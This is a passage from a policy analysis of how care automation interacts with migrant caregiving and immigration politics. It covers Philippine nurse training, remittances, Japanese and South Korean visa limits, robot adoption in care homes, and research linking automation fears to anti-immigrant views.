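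The number of nurses leaving the Philippines for the United States rose from about 1,200 in 1999 to 7,300 in 2006. Enrollment in nursing courses rose from 90,000 to over 400,000, as students switched from other subjects and private colleges opened nursing programs for them. Standards slipped, and a smaller share of graduates passed the licensing examination. But for each additional nurse who went to the United States, about 21 more people graduated and about nine more got a license, so the Philippines ended up with more nurses.

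This happened because far more people trained than could leave. Nurses in the United States earned about 13 times as much as graduates in the Philippines and could bring their families, so even a small chance of a visa made the nursing course attractive. When the visas stopped, enrollment fell, and by 2013 the difference between the two groups of provinces had disappeared.

Students who had already started were less lucky. A nursing degree takes four years, and the number of new graduates peaked at 113,484 in 2009, two years after the United States cut the visas. Some found nursing work at home, but those who failed the examination could not, and most who missed out on an American visa did not emigrate another way.

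For elder care, this suggests that a lasting fall in foreign demand could shrink training in sending countries, and that people halfway through their training when demand falls are most at risk. Even a mistaken belief that robots will soon do the work could shrink training, because students respond to the jobs they expect to find.

The effect would probably be smaller for caregivers than for nurses. The caregiver in the first example earns about four times what she could at home, not 13 times, and her visa doesn't normally let her bring her family. Her training takes months rather than years, so fewer people would be caught in the middle of it. But much of what she studies is Japanese, which is of little use in a Philippine hospital.

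Theoharides also warns that the result may not apply to the least developed countries, where colleges may be unable to expand. There, each nurse or caregiver who leaves could reduce the care available locally, so local patients could benefit if foreign demand fell.

### Caregivers for the countries they leave

Sending countries are aging too. Vietnam's population is getting older quickly, and Romania's and Bulgaria's are already similar in age to those of the countries their caregivers go to. Few migrants come to Bulgaria to replace the women who work in Austria and Germany, so an old woman in a Bulgarian village may have neither a daughter nearby nor a paid aide.

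If machines reduced the need for live-in caregivers in Vienna, some would go home, but older Romanians or Bulgarians wouldn't necessarily get more professional care, because somebody has to pay for it. A family that receives $6,800 a year from abroad could hire nearly two full-time aides at $300 a month each. If the daughter who sends that money loses her job and comes home, she can care for her mother unpaid, but the family loses the money that could have hired the aides. Many mothers would still prefer the daughter, and many families spend the money on school fees or a house and leave the care to a sister.

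Returning caregivers would help more where the state or an insurance system pays for care. Otherwise they are likely to take other work or look for jobs in another country.

### Going somewhere else

The loss would be much smaller if caregivers could move to another destination. After 2005, entertainers mostly could not. Theoharides found that provinces did not make up for the closed route by sending people elsewhere or into other jobs.

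More job offers may not lead to more migration. *Unilateral Facilitation Does Not Raise International Labor Migration from the Philippines* (Beam, McKenzie and Yang, 2016) reports a large randomized experiment that helped Filipinos look for work abroad. The most intensive help doubled the rate of job offers but had no detectable effect on how many people left. An experienced caregiver is much more likely to migrate than most people, so the result probably understates her chances of leaving. But even with an offer, she still needs a visa, money for the fees and a family that can manage without her.

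Language also limits where caregivers can go. A Filipino nurse who speaks English can apply to several countries, while a Vietnamese caregiver who has spent a year learning Japanese would have to learn German to work in Germany. Other destinations may also close to new migrant caregivers at the same time for reasons unrelated to automation, as Britain did in 2025.

The effect on remittances therefore depends largely on whether automation spreads unevenly. If Japan needed fewer caregivers while Germany and Taiwan still wanted more, the next recruits could study German or Mandarin instead, and sending countries might lose little. If cheap and capable machines reached all the rich countries within a few years, recruits would have no other country to switch to. Eastern Europeans can switch more easily, since a Romanian who loses a client in Vienna can look for one in Munich the following week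 without a visa.

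## Automation as an argument about immigration

Politicians have begun to argue about automation and immigration together, often before the machines exist. Some want fewer migrants because they expect machines to do the work, or because they think employers won't buy machines while cheap workers are available. Employers and many economists say aging countries need both migrants and machines. Labor and migrant groups suspect that governments like both because they can then avoid paying caregivers properly.

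### Cheap labor as a brake on machines

In March 2025, U.S. Vice President J.D. Vance told a technology conference in Washington that cheap labor was "a crutch that inhibits innovation". He meant both the labor companies find by moving factories abroad and the labor of immigrants. He also mentioned the argument that a higher minimum wage leads McDonald's to install more ordering kiosks.

Ziegler reports that in early November 2026 Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for policy on foreigners, called for lower visa limits in the long term because of AI. Vance thinks a shortage of cheap labor leads to automation, whereas Onoda expects automation to come anyway and reduce the need for migrants. Vance's argument therefore supports limiting migration before the machines exist, while Onoda's supports waiting until they work.

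Vance's claim has good support outside care, most clearly from the farms that mechanized after the Bracero program ended. But a shortage of workers can also discourage investment, since a care company that can't find staff for a new wing won't buy sensors for it. In *人手不足時代の外国人労働者の受け入れと共生の課題* (2026), Kobayashi, Hatanaka and colleagues, economists at the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, suggest that Japanese firms without enough staff may be missing chances to grow and therefore investing too little.

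Midori Okabe, who sits on a Japanese government panel on immigration policy, has proposed that Japan admit more workers only once wages there are rising steadily. This test would be hard to apply to care, where government supplements push up wages regardless of how scarce caregivers are.

### Employers who want both

The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, told the government in August 2026 that Japan can't avoid accepting foreign workers. It supports strict enforcement of immigration law but warns against rules that would also hurt law-abiding workers and their employers. Toshihiro Menju, an expert on Japanese immigration policy, told the German broadcaster DW that robots and more working women could not fully make up for the labor shortage.

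Kobayashi and colleagues also recommend labor-saving investment, but they expect foreign workers to raise Japan's potential growth by 0.4 percentage points a year until fiscal 2035. Potential growth is how fast an economy can expand when it makes normal use of its workers and equipment. They expect part of this increase to come from higher productivity, not just from additional workers.

Surveys of companies show strong demand for foreign staff. Nearly two-thirds of Japanese companies that already employ foreigners expect trouble running their business if they can't hire more, according to *Fast zwei Drittel der Unternehmen in Japan fürchten Folgen ohne weitere Zuwanderung* (Ziegler, 2026). FGS Global's *Japan's corporates seek foreign workers* reports that 98% of more than 140 business leaders surveyed by the newspaper Nikkei wanted more foreign workers. But these leaders were looking for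 skills such as marketing, engineering and AI development, so the survey is weak evidence of demand for foreign caregivers.

Such surveys can't settle the argument with Vance, because a company that had come to depend on cheap labor would give the same answer as one that could find no machine to buy.

### Paying caregivers more

GAATW argues that care work is undervalued, particularly when migrants do it. The Korea Times' *Korea must treat foreign elder care workers as skilled pros* (2026) reports similar views from South Korean experts, who don't want employers to treat foreign caregivers as cheap labor.

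In 2024, South Korea's central bank proposed letting households hire foreign caregivers directly through private contracts, which would have exempted these workers from the minimum wage. According to Asia Business Daily, the bank expected a shortage of between 610,000 and 1.55 million care service workers by 2042 and considered hiring foreign workers inevitable. Families would have been able to afford care because they would have paid these caregivers less than the minimum wage guaranteed to other workers.

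Higher pay would be expensive, though perhaps less than people fear. If all of Japan's 2.126 million care workers earned the full-time average of ¥340,000 a month, a 10% raise would cost about ¥870 billion a year, roughly ¥7,000 per resident. The actual cost would be lower because many work part-time.

Raising caregivers' wages could also do what Vance wants without turning migrants away, because higher wages give employers more reason to buy machines, as with the kiosks at McDonald's. But public fees would have to rise enough to cover both the machines and the wages.

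Better pay probably can't fill all the vacancies in the fastest-aging countries. In *Eldercare workforce*, a study for the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, Kwon (2026) says South Korea must improve care jobs but that incentives for Korean workers won't be enough. Kwon also wants the country to admit more foreign caregivers and use more robots.

### Japan tightens and expands at the same time

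In the September 2025 race to lead Japan's ruling party, Shinjiro Koizumi called for restrictions on the number of foreign workers. His rival Sanae Takaichi promised to tackle illegal immigration but was cautious about such restrictions, according to Jiji Press' *LDP Leader Candidate Koizumi Calls for Curbs on Foreign Labor* (2025). By November, Takaichi was prime minister and, under questioning from a populist party, promised to set ceilings for the foreign worker programs (Kyodo News' *Japan PM Takaichi vows proper management of foreign workers*).

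The government soon began to use technology to justify lower numbers. In December 2025, it proposed about 805,000 places on the Specified Skilled Worker visa across all sectors, down from 820,000. It said higher productivity, including through greater use of digital technology, made the reduction possible, according to Times of Oman's *Japan to overhaul foreign labour system with new 426,000 worker cap*. In a policy speech in February 2026, Takaichi said that Japan should allow for productivity gains when estimating how many workers it will need (内閣官房's *第221回国会における高市内閣総理大臣施政方針演説* (2026)).

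Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Regierung prüft eine Obergrenze für die Einwanderung von Ausländern* that the government also plans to decide by the end of March 2027 how many foreigners may live and work in Japan. The idea came from its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, which wanted an overall cap. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Japan debate begins on imposing a cap*, the coalition agreement instead uses the term "quantitative management" to avoid a quarrel within Takaichi's party. Tokyo Weekender reports that Onoda backs this approach, and that the options include a limit on foreigners' share of the population and separate limits for particular visa types.

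A limit on foreigners' share of the population could cause problems for elder care. The number of Japanese citizens is falling by about 900,000 a year, so if Japan set the limit at 5%, the number of foreigners allowed would fall by about 47,000 a year while the number of very old people kept rising. Caregivers would also compete for places with students, engineers and the children of other migrants.

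For now, the number of foreigners in Japan is growing fast. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *在留外国人、6月末で428万1026人 半年で15万5631人増え過去最多 特定技能は1年で3割増* that the country had 4,281,026 foreign residents at the end of June 2026, 324,407 more than a year earlier. The long-term forecast that the Japan Association of New Economy cites, in which foreigners make up 10.8% of the population by 2070, assumes net immigration of only about 164,000 a year. The number of people on the Specified Skilled Worker visa rose by about 30% in a year, to more than 440,000. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Unternehmen benötigen immer mehr ausländische Arbeitskräfte* that companies keep hiring foreigners to fill vacancies despite the government's policy.

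In the same month that Onoda called for lower limits, officials drafted a plan to add 20,000 places for caregivers on that visa. The plan is compatible with Onoda's call, which was about the long term, because it took the places from the training program. ANU Crawford School's *Japan narrows path to citizenship amid labour shortages* gives a broader explanation, that Takaichi's government accepts foreigners as workers but is reluctant to accept them as members of the nation.

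That distinction could hurt elder care, where experience matters. In 2026, the government announced plans to raise residence application fees sharply and tighten the conditions for permanent residence, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Moving Fast to Tighten Regulations on Foreigners* (2026). A caregiver who has passed the national examination in Japanese may have other choices by then. KDI found that more than a third of foreigners who had qualified as care workers in Japan went home, which it attributed to poor conditions and long hours.

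### South Korea has few migrants and few robots

South Korea's caregiver shortage is much larger than its visa figures suggest. KDI projects that demand for long-term care in 2043 will be more than 2.4 times its 2023 level and that the country will need 990,000 more caregivers, according to Asia Business Daily's *KDI Focus, April Issue*. It also projects that the number of caregivers will peak at 806,000 in 2034 and then fall, and that seven in ten will be 60 or older by 2043.

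By these figures, the country would need roughly 1.7 million caregivers in total. If every provider saved 4% of its care hours, the middle estimate for a well-equipped nursing home, that number would fall by about 68,000, only 7% of the additional workers.

A pilot program that began in July 2024 lets up to 400 foreign graduates of Korean colleges a year work in care facilities once they qualify. EconoTimes' *South Korea Considers Eldercare Tech Jobs for Youth* (2026) reports that, according to the legislator Ahn Cheol-soo, ministry records show 41 visas through September 2026: none in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 23 in 2026. (A justice ministry table gives 15 for 2025.) Because these numbers are far below 400 a year, the limit has excluded almost nobody.

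Ahn thinks the program may fail to attract people because participants can't work for companies that send caregivers to private homes. Of the 7,623 foreign caregivers in South Korea at the end of 2025, 71% worked for such companies. But most of them hold other visas and may have different reasons for preferring home care. Kwon told Asia Business Daily that the pilot lures students into low-skilled jobs with the promise of residence. She would rather select people who want to do care work from the start, train them, and then give them a visa for that occupation.

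In October 2026, a government committee proposed jobs for young people who would help care providers use AI, robots and other devices, especially in regions that are losing population. The proposal still needs consultation and approval. The jobs could make the machines more useful, but they might do little for the supply of caregivers if they involved no hands-on care, such as washing and feeding people.

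South Korea does not fit well with Vance's argument that migrant labor delays automation. Migrants made up less than 1% of its caregivers in 2023, but few of its large nursing homes have care robots. In KDI's survey of facilities licensed for at least 80 residents, 89.1% said they needed care robots and only 6.4% had any. Japan has far more foreign caregivers, yet 15.8% of its residential services had transfer aids in 2025 and 47.2% had monitoring devices.

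The surveys cover different facilities and devices, and Japan has subsidized robots for longer. South Korea also has another source of cheap labor, since most of its caregivers are women in their 50s and 60s. If, as Vance could fairly reply, cheap labor of any kind delays automation, then limiting immigration isn't enough to bring in machines. Of the Korean facilities, 72% said they needed help with the cost of buying or renting them.

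### Does fear of machines turn people against immigrants?

Fear of automation could also affect immigration by changing how people vote. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with a total of 31,581 participants. Seven used existing American and European survey data from 1986 to 2017, in which people who worried more about automation had more negative views of immigrants. Other studies linked this worry to a belief that immigrants threaten both jobs and the national culture. In an experiment, participants who had to decide whom a company should lay off discriminated more against immigrants when the layoffs were due to automation.

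The survey results are correlations. People who dislike change may dislike both robots and immigrants, without either feeling causing the other. With this many participants, even a weak relationship will be statistically significant, so significance doesn't show that automation explains much of the hostility. The experiment is better evidence of cause, but reactions to an imaginary layoff may not carry over to how people vote on immigration.

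In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), Nicole Wu used a national survey from the 2016 American election to show that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements, even after controlling for the usual explanations of such views. Wu argues that people blame foreigners for losses that machines cause. This is plausible, although workers in such jobs may also face real competition from imports.

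*Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines votes rather than opinions, in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a taxi. The researchers therefore estimated exposure from the jobs that people of a given age, sex, education and region would probably have had before robots spread, how easy those jobs were to automate, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. People with greater exposure were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. The result held when the researchers controlled for nativism, so it doesn't simply reflect dislike of foreigners. However, votes are only an indirect measure of attitudes to immigrants, because people vote for these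 parties for many reasons.

Telling people about automation may not change their views on immigration. In three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang informed American workers about the effect of automation on jobs. They became more convinced that machines threatened American jobs, but their preferences on immigration, trade and welfare didn't change. Losing a job, or living among people who have, probably affects these preferences more than reading about automation does.

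Most of this research concerns factory robots and workers who fear for their jobs. Japanese caregivers have less reason to fear for theirs, since there are about four vacancies for every applicant. The hostility that affects migrant caregivers may come from people in other occupations. If AI eliminates office jobs, some of the people who lose them may vote to restrict immigration in general, and care homes would then lose recruits even if no care had been automated. Okabe warned the panel that far-right parties had gained support in Europe before foreigners made up 10% of the population.

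### Would older people rather have a robot?

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has argued that many people in Japan prefer robots to foreign caregivers because robots bring no cultural differences or memories of the war. The claim is well known, but few surveys seem to compare attitudes toward the two directly, and most cover robots or foreigners separately.

Opinions about care robots vary greatly with the country and the question. In a 2013 poll by Japan's Cabinet Office, about 65% of people said that if they needed care at home, they would want their caregivers to use robots. In a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, 41% of American adults were interested in a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. A 2012 survey for the European Commission found that 60% of EU citizens wanted to ban robots from the care of children, older people and people with disabilities.

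The Japanese question was about robots that help a caregiver, whereas the American one described a robot that provides care. The same person could easily welcome a hoist but reject a machine that replaces all human company, so the gap between 65% and 41% isn't good evidence that Japanese people like robots more. All three surveys are also old, and their respondents were adults of all ages, most of whom had never needed care or used such a machine.

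The Korea Times cites a Japanese survey in which 69.8% of respondents said foreign care workers provided better service than their Japanese colleagues. This contradicts the idea that foreigners are a last resort, but respondents were judging quality, not choosing between a person and a machine.

A better survey would ask older care recipients about particular tasks. Someone might prefer a machine to help them use the toilet, where a stranger's presence is embarrassing, and a caregiver from Vietnam for conversation. The survey would also have to include the options people may face, such as a foreign caregiver tonight, a local one after a long wait, or a sensor with nobody in the room.

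### Limits take effect at once

Japan's restaurant industry shows how quickly a visa limit can affect care. *Japan will Aufnahmestopp für ausländische Arbeitskräfte teilweise aufheben* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the April 2026 halt on admitting new foreign workers worsened staff shortages in the kitchens of nursing homes, hospitals and schools, and that by mid-October the government planned to lift part of it. Restaurants outside the big cities were still struggling in late November, according to *Regional Eateries Hit Hard by Halt on New Foreign Worker Admissions* (2026). Six months was apparently too short a time for machines to replace the missing cooks.

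Care machines spread slowly by comparison. The share of Japanese residential facilities with monitoring devices rose by nearly six percentage points a year between fiscal 2022 and late 2025. The table assumes that facilities would adopt a full set of machines at the same pace, and that half of all care work takes place in facilities. It compares the labor this would save with the increase in caregivers on the Specified Skilled Worker visa, which was 26,332 in the year to March 2026.

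| Share of hours a fully equipped facility saves | Caregivers replaced by a year's spread | Compared with a year's growth in visa holders |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,400 | 9% |
| 10% | 6,100 | 23% |
| 20% | 12,200 | 46% |

If Japan stopped this growth in migrant caregivers, machines that saved 4% of a facility's hours would make up for less than a tenth of the missing caregivers each year. To replace them all at this pace of installation, each newly equipped facility would have to save about 43% of its hours.

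AI is improving fast, and a machine that saved 43% may be plausible by the late 2030s. Care homes might also buy machines faster if they couldn't find staff. But providers have to buy, install and learn to use a machine before it saves any time. Even software may be slow to reach caregivers. OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace* found that health care and welfare workers were less likely than others to use AI at work. OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* found no clear evidence that AI was significantly reducing the number of jobs in Japan.

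Expecting robots too early also does more harm than expecting them too late. If Japan admits 20,000 caregivers and good robots arrive sooner than expected, most of the visas expire within five years and the government can issue fewer new ones. If it turns the caregivers away and the robots are late, some old people wait longer for someone to wash them or take them to the toilet, and nobody can make up for the missed care later. This favors setting visa limits according to the hours of work that machines have already saved. Relying on temporary visas also puts much of the risk on the migrants, who may have borrowed money to come and may want to stay, so the government owes them honest information about their prospects.

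Japan's expert panel on the two worker programs has proposed something similar. Its members want officials to check the productivity gains assumed in the visa limits against actual results and to avoid unrealistic targets, according to an Immigration Services Agency summary. The agency replied that it would examine the results when it sets the limits for the five years from April 2029. Until then, the limit for care will probably still be based on the assumption that machines have made 47,100 caregivers unnecessary.
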